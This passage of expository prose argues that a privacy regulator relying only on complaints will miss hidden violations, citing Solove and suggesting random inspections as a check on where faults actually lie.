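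But a regulator that only follows up complaints will mostly find the faults that people can see. Solove notes that people readily notice when a company ignores their request, while many other violations happen "in the shadows". The regulator may never hear, for example, about a bank that answers letters but uses the wrong income figure. It could guard against this by choosing some organisations to inspect at random, including ones that nobody has complained about. If these turned out to be as bad as the organisations inspected after complaints, it would know that complaints were a poor guide to where the faults are.
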